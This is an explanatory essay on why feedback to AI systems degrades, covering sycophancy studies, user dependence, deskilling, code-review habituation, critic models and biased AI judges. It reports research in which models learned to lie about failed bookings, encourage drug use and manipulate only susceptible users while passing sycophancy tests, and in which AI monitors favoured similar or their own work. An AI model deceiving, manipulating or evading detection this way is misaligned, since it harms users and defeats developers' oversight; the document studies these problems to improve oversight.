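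### Learning whom to flatter

If the model is also in training, a profile can reveal which users reward flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The users were simulated by other language models, which rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers took the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, trained the model to produce more of the first and fewer of the second, and started again. They used four settings:

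- Someone wants support for a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage it, and told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea.
- Someone asks the model to book a table or a ticket, but the booking tool fails, which the user can't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- Someone is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping a dose of medicine after a transplant. The model learned to leave out the dangers, because simulated users who went ahead felt good at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
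- Someone asks a political question that reveals their opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, even with support for violence.

The model had behaved well almost everywhere before this training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This alone is not very surprising, since the researchers had set up the simulated users to reward that behaviour.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful answers. The model's memory held notes on each user's character. After training, it gave harmful answers to the susceptible users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. For example, a user named Mateo sent the same message about losing his temper with his staff and wife in two versions of the test. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his courage and offered to look for the causes of his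 anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him his wife should be more submissive.

Such a model is hard to detect. It scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy as it did before training, and a tester who opens a new chat gives it no history to react to. In further experiments where half the users were susceptible, the model could sometimes distinguish them from the others by small differences in their first messages, although less reliably.

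Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the tests, which could make a harmful model look safe. In the second, a different language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed the harmful ones before training, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, one of which used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them.

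The veto often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of them instead. When one user asked for a film festival pass and mentioned a worry about reading subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a trailer, without mentioning that the booking tool had failed. In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones the veto let through.

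Nobody knows how many real users resemble the simulated ones, and a human judge might have done better than GPT-4o-mini. Still, the experiment shows one advantage of paid raters. A model normally knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge it, so training cannot teach it to exploit that person's weaknesses.

### Do users mark down what harms them?

Simulated users rewarded harmful answers because the researchers told them to. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real people also reward such answers. It first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do, and reported that they did so "49% more often than humans", which almost certainly means percentage points. On everyday questions asking for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models'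 figures are labelled with their distance from that 39%. These distances average 48, which puts the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate, whereas a 48% increase would put them at only 58%.

The 49 figure also matches the average of the results from three sets of questions, which were 48, 51 and 47. The 51 comes from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero and a percentage increase can't be calculated. The 47 is the rate at which the models endorsed statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature.

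These rates, including the 87% approval rate for the advice questions, count only answers that clearly took a side, which for those questions was typically 885 out of 3,027. The rates also varied widely between models. On the Reddit posts, Google's Gemini endorsed the author 18% of the time and a Qwen model 79%, The Decoder reports.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to affirm the participant's actions or to question them. On seven-point scales, participants who got the affirming version felt about one point more strongly that they had been right and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted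 it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

A developer who trained a model on those ratings would train it towards the affirming version. When people were told that the advice came from an AI, they trusted it less than advice they thought a human had written, but it swayed them just as much.

It is not certain how much harm the ratings did not reflect. Participants brought their own conflicts, and nobody established who had been at fault, so some of the reassurance may have been deserved. The other two experiments are clearer because participants imagined being someone the Reddit community had blamed in a dispute, and they also rated the affirming answer more highly. There was no neutral chatbot for comparison because participants tended to take neutral answers as approval. Everyone gave their ratings within minutes, before they could have followed the advice and regretted it.

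Evidence on later ratings comes from the company that makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 without showing the researchers any user's text. They looked for exchanges that could give people false beliefs, or lead them to judgments and actions that did not reflect their own values. The most common severe form, in which the model confirmed delusions or invented information, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe forms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

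In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. In its summary of the research, Anthropic adds that ratings for such conversations tended to be poor when the users appeared to have acted on the model's advice. Some people who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them came back and said things like "it wasn't me".

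Users seem to rate a conversation lower once they have felt its harm, but only if they return to it, and many probably never do. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their count of people who were visibly harmed as a lower bound. This delay matters more when the training cycle is short. Cursor's users usually react to an edit within an hour, which suits a five-hour cycle. If a chatbot company used the same cycle, feedback from a user who took a week to regret a conversation would arrive about 33 versions too late.

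Ratings can also introduce the error into training when no user is involved. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers as a reward model does. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for harm.

### How closely this resembles a court

If any of these cases resembles a court of flatterers, the model is the courtier and the users are in the ruler's place. The users come away misinformed about their quarrels or bookings. In Williams's simulations, the model even learned the weaknesses of individual users.

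The developer also resembles a ruler in that it receives favourable reports that hide a fault and may discount advisers who sense one, as OpenAI did with its expert testers. But the reports are favourable for a different reason. Saddam's officers reported that their units were ready when they knew otherwise, whereas the people who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up presumably did like its answers. Their ratings honestly showed that they were pleased, but OpenAI mistakenly treated the ratings as a measure of quality.

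The argument from royal courts first requires that people praise a system to get something from it, and nobody did so in these cases. The cases therefore support the view that a learning system spoils its own feedback much more than the view that dependents will flatter it. The loop is close to performative prediction, since the model's answers change the mood and beliefs of the people who then judge them. Composer's broken tool calls spoiled the feedback without changing anyone's mood or beliefs, because they changed only which attempts were scored.

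Users were also free to object. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within four days of starting the release, partly because users complained, whereas Mao's officials kept exaggerating after he had ordered them to stop. But users can object only to faults they notice. GPT-4o's flattery was crude enough to notice, while a model that flattered one user in fifty might have stayed in service.

Sharma and colleagues found a few users who treated Claude as a ruler, calling it "Master", asking its permission for everyday decisions and telling it that it knew better than they did. These users are the closest in this evidence to courtiers, but they seem to have wanted guidance, and nothing in the study suggests that they slanted their feedback to win favour.

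The evidence on whether feedback gets worse over time is also thin. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this happened because the models changed, users came to trust them more, or different people started leaving ratings.

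## Does feedback get worse as people come to depend on an AI system?

There is very little direct evidence. No published study seems to have followed the same people as they came to rely more on an AI system while also checking whether their judgments of it were right.

Indirect evidence suggests several ways feedback could get worse. Dissatisfied users may leave, and those who stay may lose the skill to judge the system's work or stop checking it because checking takes too long. People may also hold back criticism because the system controls something they need, as Saddam Hussein's officers did with him.

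### Dissatisfied users leave

Suppose 1,000 people use a system and 300 of them are dissatisfied. Each month half of the dissatisfied users leave, and everyone else stays.

| Month | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| 1 | 700 | 150 | 82% |
| 2 | 700 | 75 | 90% |

Approval rises by 20 points although the system is the same and nobody has changed their mind.

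New users reduce the distortion but may not remove it. Suppose 5% of satisfied users also leave each month, and the company replaces everyone who leaves with newcomers, 30% of whom are dissatisfied. Approval then settles at about 96%. The newcomers' ratings would still show 70% approval, so a developer who looked at them separately would see the problem. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows theoretically how users joining and leaving can also bias live tests of a recommender.

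Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, measured this kind of selection in logs from a voice assistant on American smartphones. They took one request from each of about 14,000 users, had people label whether the answer was helpful, and compared users with similar habits and devices. An unhelpful answer made people less likely to use the assistant again soon. The gap peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about a day and faded within about a week.

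One study followed 5,000 users of an assistant over six months. Newcomers worded their requests less predictably than established users and asked about a wider range of things, but over time their requests came to resemble everyone else's. The newcomers who soon gave up had made the most unusual requests, which were nearly three times as likely to get an unhelpful answer. Others stayed and learned to ask for what the assistant could do. The logs therefore came to contain fewer of the requests it handled badly, and a developer who tested it on a sample from the logs would overrate it.

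Xiu and colleagues calculate that if 60% of users were satisfied, a survey of active users could show 68%. This assumes that satisfied users are 30 percentage points more likely to return. The largest gap the researchers measured after a single bad answer was 3.2 points, which would produce a survey result of about 61%. Repeated bad answers could well have a larger effect than one, but the logs don't show that the bias is as large as in the example.

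Dependence may reduce the bias that arises when dissatisfied users leave and stop giving feedback. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that customers who can easily leave have less reason to complain. An employee whose company requires a particular AI tool can't leave, so if she dislikes it, her low ratings are still recorded. This bias should be strongest for systems that people can do without.

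### Losing the skill to judge

Users who stay may become worse at noticing mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that points out possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

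Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and sex.

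The study was observational, and critics have suggested other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the clinics did 795 colonoscopies before the software arrived and 1,382 after, including those with AI, so tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

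van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably, they argue, and turn their attention to other parts of the job. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter.

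*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same effect in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
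|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results before and after AI differed by more than chance could explain. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small change.

The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the tool is gone. But people who give an AI system feedback are in a situation closer to that of the Polish doctors, because they judge the system while still relying on it.

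Weaker doctors could also make the software look better than it is. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues asked whether some doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse from using AI. If all the doctors in those groups had lost 6 percentage points, as in Poland, their decline would account for three-quarters of the apparent 8-point benefit. Zhou thinks this explanation is hard to support without knowing which of those doctors had used AI before.

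Programmers who use AI while learning may never acquire some of the skills they need to judge its work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant, then gave everyone a quiz without AI. The assisted group did not complete the learning task significantly faster and scored about 4 points lower out of 27 on the quiz. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to tell the AI's developer when its code is wrong.

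Four participants who had the assistant write all the code scored 39% on average, while seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

Two other studies found weaker skills only among some users. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, unless they also appeared on elite contest rosters.

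None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what years of reliance do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show whether they are learning, while the controlled studies that do measure learning are small.

### When checking costs more than it saves

A user who is able to find a mistake may still not look for it. Suppose checking an answer takes ten minutes and always reveals any mistake, while a missed mistake wastes an hour of the user's time later. Checking saves time on average only if more than one answer in six is wrong.

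| Share of answers that are wrong | Time that checking saves, on average | Does the user check? | Faults reported per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 minutes | Yes | 300 |
| 20% | 12 minutes | Yes | 200 |
| 15% | 9 minutes | No | 0 |
| 5% | 3 minutes | No | 0 |

When the share of wrong answers falls from 20% to 15%, reported faults fall from 200 to none, and the developer can no longer see the 150 that remain. In practice reports would fall more gradually, because some people always check and some faults become obvious later. Longer answers also discourage checking. If each took 20 minutes to check, users would stop checking even with 30% of answers wrong.

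Code review is a real example, in which a colleague approves a programmer's proposed change (called a pull request), comments on it or asks for corrections. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by AI coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, while requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the first and last tenth of reviews. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and reviewers did not become more lenient towards people. In January they approved human work more often than the agents' work, but by June they approved the agents' work about 10 percentage points more often in the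 same projects.

Yu and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that reviewers got used to approving and inspected less. They acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, and the companies behind the agents released updates during the year. If the code improved, more approvals would be justified. Approvals also tend to need fewer comments than refusals, so the rise in approvals may explain part of the fall in comments. Programmers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents, much as the voice assistant's users learned what to ask. The study is the closest anyone has come to measuring a decline in feedback, but it can't show that the feedback became less accurate.

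Reviewers also face much more code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that in leading open-source AI projects, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted code and to 46% for other code. The fall in both suggests that volume is part of the cause, though programmers may not have marked all the code that AI helped write. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

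*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The target eventually came within reach, but partly because staff began reviewing code differently. Human attention became the bottleneck.

Programmers often say they are more careful with AI code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written changes when they were unsure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that 62.5% of respondents had started checking tests, security and unusual cases more thoroughly. Both findings are self-reported, and respondents may be less careful when they are busy. Some practitioners whose public comments appear in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) admit that clean-looking code makes reviewers relax and approve faster.

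Careful reviewers can also give less useful feedback, since a one-line refusal is honest but teaches the author, human or machine, very little. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 6% of respondents described sending shorter, checklist-like replies with less explanation when a submission looked like raw AI output.

### Fear, favour and politeness

Algorithms now help decide who gets a job interview, a delivery shift or a place near the top of search results, so people may have reason to behave in ways the algorithms favor. Researchers have mostly studied how these people behave, rather than what they tell the companies that use the algorithms about them.

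Some people change what they say to suit a machine. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), by Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse, reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who expected an AI system to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional than people who expected a human assessor, because they believed this was what an AI system values. Prendergast's worker similarly shifts his report towards what he thinks the boss believes. However, the participants were describing themselves rather than judging the system.

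Hatim Rahman spent more than three years studying a freelance platform for *The Invisible Cage* (2021). The platform's algorithm scored workers by criteria that the company kept secret. Some freelancers experimented to raise their scores, while others cut back their activity on the platform. Their choice depended partly on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had already dropped. This is some of the best evidence that dependence on a platform changes what people let its algorithm observe.

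Min Kyung Lee and colleagues found in *Working with Machines* (2015) that Uber and Lyft drivers used online forums to work out together how the software assigned rides. Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson later described drivers who agreed to log off at the same time so that the software would register a shortage and raise fares. These drivers were gaming the system rather than flattering it, but they still knowingly gave it false information to get something it controlled, which made the company's data wrong.

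People can also become more lenient raters when their ratings matter more to the person being rated. In *Reputation Inflation*, Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden found that employers' ratings of freelancers on an online labour market rose over the years. They attribute much of the rise to employers' reluctance to harm workers who depended on good scores. Users might feel similarly protective of an AI system they relied on. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. It is unknown whether such users would inflate their ratings to save a model.

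Users may defer to an AI system because they fear how other people will judge them if they don't. Allan Tucker of Brunel University suggested to the Science Media Centre that a doctor might find it less risky to agree with an AI system than to explain later why they had overruled it. He offered this as opinion, not data, but the motive is plausible, and it would grow stronger as hospitals came to treat the system's advice as the standard.

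People may also soften criticism out of politeness. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney had participants work with a computer and then evaluate it on the same machine, on a different one or on paper. Participants gave kinder evaluations on the machine they had used. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated an early experiment of this kind and found that people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. She suggested that the effect may apply only to new kinds of technology. Chatbots are new and much more like people, so the old result could hold for them. If it does, a chatbot that asks "Was this helpful?" would get kinder answers than a separate form.

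### What improves the signal

Rapid growth limits distortions in feedback for a while, because many of the people rating the system are newcomers who have not yet adapted to it or lost any skill. These distortions should therefore be clearest once growth slows and long-standing users supply most of the ratings.

A widely used system also produces more evidence of outcomes, such as programs that crashed or cancers that doctors found later. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to complain, and where failures appear quickly, it should more than make up for users becoming less vigilant.

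Public complaints reach developers even when ratings don't. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users exposed flattery by proposing ideas they knew were bad, pretending to be someone else, and putting the same question to a rival chatbot. They shared these tests in public, where OpenAI could read them. But some users, especially isolated or distressed ones, welcomed the affirmation.

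Rival products let users compare systems, which may restore some independence to their judgment. They also make it easier for critics to leave, and those who do stop giving feedback. Comparison does not reveal a mistake that competing models share, as GPT-4 and Llama may have done when they labelled the New York discussions in similar ways.

### A study that could show the decline

Rising approval can't show that feedback is getting worse, because the system may have improved. A better study would use answers whose quality experts had already established:

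1. Researchers randomly assign some teams in a company to use an AI system for most of their work and others to use it for a little.
2. They mix answers with known faults into the system's ordinary output, on tasks where a mistake does no lasting harm, after telling everyone that this will happen at times.
3. Every few months they measure how often each group reports the planted faults, and how often it wrongly rejects sound answers.
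4. They go on testing people who stop using the system.

Feedback would be getting worse if heavy users' catch rate for planted faults fell over time while light users' did not. To reliably detect a difference between catch rates of 60% and 50%, researchers would need about 390 planted faults in each group. They would need more in practice, because judgments by the same person tend to be similar.

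Small changes to the test could then identify the cause.

| Change to the test | Likely cause if the missing reports return |
|---|---|
| Count the people who left | Dissatisfied users had dropped out |
| Give people plenty of time and pay them for each fault they find | Checking had cost more than it saved |
| Make reports anonymous and keep them from managers and from the system | People had feared consequences or hoped for favour |

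If none of these changes helped, and the heavy users had caught as many faults as the light users at the start, lost skill would be the most likely explanation.

This design tests reliance, but a system can also have power over people who hardly use it. To test the effect of power, researchers could let the system assign shifts in some randomly chosen teams and only advise the managers who assign them in the rest. If power makes feedback worse, workers whose shifts the system assigns should report fewer of its faults than workers in the other teams, and the difference should shrink when reports are anonymous.

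## Which protections for honest feedback work on AI systems?

A study with planted faults could show that feedback is getting worse but would not fix the problem. Most proposed fixes are meant to recreate conditions that airline crews already had when crew resource management (CRM) taught them to challenge a captain.

| What helps a cockpit challenge work | First officer | Paid rater | User |
|---|---|---|---|
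| Shared fate | Dies in the same crash | Usually loses nothing if the verdict is wrong | Bears the cost, but often late or without noticing the cause |
| Training | Qualified on the same aircraft | Varies, and often falls short of the subject | Usually none |
| Independent instruments | Fuel gauge, altimeter, warning systems | Searches and tests, for some tasks | The same, if they take the time |
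| Protected reporting | Confidential scheme run by NASA | Little to fear from the model | Little to fear, unless an employer or the system itself is watching |

Shared fate is the hardest of these protections to provide. A developer can pay raters extra for correct verdicts, but the evaluators in Wen's study had such a bonus and still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

Skill is easier to supply. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind in which raters working alone judged 75.1% of sentences correctly at first and 82.7% in a later round. Practice probably explains much of the improvement, though weaker raters may also have left. But experience in a field doesn't always cover what a particular task requires. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's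 contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they sometimes didn't know the code libraries involved.

What most users lack is an instrument that doesn't depend on the system they are judging.

### Recording a judgment first

In the labelling and X-ray studies, raters who judged before seeing an AI's answer kept most of their judgments. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) provides more evidence that the order matters. In one experiment, people read some background and saw a suggested number, in either order, then estimated the true value. On a scale where 0 means repeating the suggestion and 1 means reaching the true value, they averaged 0.51 when the suggestion came first and 0.68 when it came last. If the truth were 100 and the suggestion 20, those scores would mean estimates of about 61 and 74.

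The evidence is indirect, because both groups saw the suggestion before they answered. The exact figures may also be unreliable, since the reported effect size is 0.52 but the averages imply about 0.8.

Recording a judgment before seeing an AI's does not stop people from revising it towards the AI's afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates from tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final answer. They gave the AI's estimate about half the weight in that answer. This would be sensible if the AI were as accurate as the expert, but the experts moved towards its estimate whether that made their answer better or worse, and they moved further under time pressure. A developer who wants an independent signal should therefore use the first judgment.

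*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies a similar rule to a social science workflow, in which researchers must settle each decision before they can see the estimates that depend on it. Its designers did not record how long the researchers spent on each decision, so it is unclear whether some approved them without much thought.

In many tasks, raters can't record their own judgment before seeing the system's output. A rater can diagnose an X-ray before seeing the model's diagnosis, but can't judge an essay before reading it, and people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. If relying on the system has weakened a rater's skill, a judgment recorded first will be independent but poor.

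### Critic models

A critic model points out faults in another model's work so that a rater knows where to look. OpenAI's 2024 critic model, CriticGPT, reviewed code. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, knowing which bug a good critique should find.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those by human contractors in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it also invented more problems. Contractors who started from its comments and edited them wrote critiques about as complete as its own, with fewer invented problems. They often deleted comments but seldom added any.

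OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critique did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the people who saw critiques reviewed only flagged answers and read the critique before judging. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the improved ratings would write better code, and they warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

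Jain and colleagues later tested how much of an AI assistant's work raters should see. They focused on 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. It was right on only 60.5% of these, less often than the raters were.

- Showing raters only the search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant's own verdict was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy did not fall (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).
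- Showing its reasoning and verdicts as well raised accuracy to 86% where it was right, but made raters significantly worse where it was wrong.
- Showing two opposing arguments made no measurable difference in either case, perhaps because raters ignored them.

The best arrangement left the cases where the AI was confident to the AI and gave the rest to several people who saw the evidence. It reached 91.3% accuracy over all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. By the later round, the raters had improved and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

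Xu and colleagues found a much smaller gain across a wider range of tasks. Dividing the questions between people and GPT-5-mini produced 69.3% correct answers, against 68.9% for the model alone. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was no help in deciding which questions to pass to people. Splitting hard questions into parts and giving people the parts the model was unsure about worked better, with gains of 10 to 25 percentage points on searchable facts, long passages and difficult exam questions. This method did not help with spotting deception, presumably because the parts covered the topic of a conversation and not whether someone in it was lying.

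### Rating after the outcome

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose in *RLHS* to show raters the consequences first. Letting real people suffer bad advice would be slow and unethical, so a separate model simulates what happens after the user acts. This model does not see the conversation, and the method depends on that:

- *Immediate value* is the user's average benefit over the outcomes that the user expects after talking to the chatbot.
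- *Hindsight value* is the user's average benefit over the outcomes that the separate model predicts.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A set with 8K is worth 0.8 to them, one without it −1, and no purchase 0. The separate model gives one set a 40% chance of having 8K. If the chatbot falsely promises that it does and the shopper becomes 90% sure, the immediate value is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62. The hindsight value is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.28, whatever the chatbot claimed. An honest answer that leads to no purchase scores 0, so the false promise scores higher than honesty on immediate ratings but lower in hindsight. The separate model may be wrong about the television, but the chatbot can't raise its hindsight score by making the shopper more optimistic.

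Liang and colleagues trained small open models in both ways, with a larger model playing the shoppers. They then had 200 people shop with the resulting chatbots.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight away (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Actual benefit | Purchases regretted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

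A developer who saw only the first column of ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

The shop was an easy case because the researchers had set each shopper's requirement and knew which products met it. Advice about a career or a marriage is harder to judge, since it can take years to play out and other causes affect the result. Hindsight also fails if the system has changed what people want. Bob, the invented user whom an AI turned into a conspiracy theorist, would be satisfied with his conversion when he looked back on it.

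### Whether AI judges become yes-men

OpenAI trained CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same starting model. Critics that share training with the systems they judge may also share their blind spots.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure of similarity builds on an older formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

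Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they matched on 91%, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to each answer.

Goel and colleagues found that nine AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. One Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct, against 41%). Excluding a judge from marking its own work is therefore not enough to prevent this bias. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

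Models also judge work more leniently when it appears to be their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output than when a user presented it in a fresh conversation. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect. In one test of code correctness, the chance that a model would rate a working program above a faulty one fell from 99% to 89% when the model judged its own work in the same reply. Developers who test a monitor only on other models' work may miss this problem. Starting a new conversation for each judgment avoids much of it.

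Copies of a model also conform when they can see one another's answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of small models exchange reasoning on hard maths and science questions and then vote. The copies adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. In the worst case, the vote went to a wrong answer on about a third of the questions even though at least one copy had found the right one. Seeing just two other answers produced strong conformity. Copies that revised their answers alone did as well or better and processed less than half as much text. These models had only seven or eight billion weights, and larger ones might conform less.

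Instructions may not keep AI feedback honest. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), telling debating models to maximize a score for correct answers did not stop them from switching from right answers to wrong ones. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that a debate's outcome depends on how agreeable the debaters and judges are.

None of these models had anything to gain by agreeing, so they are more like advisers with the same education than like courtiers. But a developer who trains a model on an AI judge's scores puts that model in the position of Prendergast's worker, whose pay depends on matching the boss. A model that vetoes harmful training conversations before another model learns from them has the same weakness. Judges from a different developer, working separately, would help as long as they make different mistakes.

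### Evidence from outside

Tests, recorded results and outside evaluators can provide feedback that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Wen's control run showed the benefit by rewarding correct answers, but developers can do this only where they know the right answers.

Outside evaluators may also have reasons to avoid criticizing developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that a government safety institute will not say anything that displeases the developer whose model it tests. It offers no evidence for this, but the incentive is plausible if the institute needs the developer's permission to see the next model. An evaluator that relies on a developer for access would need some of the independence that NASA's reporting scheme gave pilots, for example through a legal right to test.

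### Testing systems that keep learning

Tests done at release go out of date if a system keeps learning. The Oxford essay describes an imaginary coding assistant that refuses some risky requests. Users who push back are usually legitimate professionals, so the assistant gradually learns that giving in pleases people. After six months it refuses much less often, although nobody has lied to it or attacked it.

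Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting copies of a system through many simulated histories before release to see what it could become, then using monitors to forecast how each deployed copy will change. Such changes can be hard to anticipate. In one case they mention, rewarding a "nerdy" personality made a model talk more about goblins. Testing after every update would be ideal, but they consider it infeasible when each user's copy changes often and differently.

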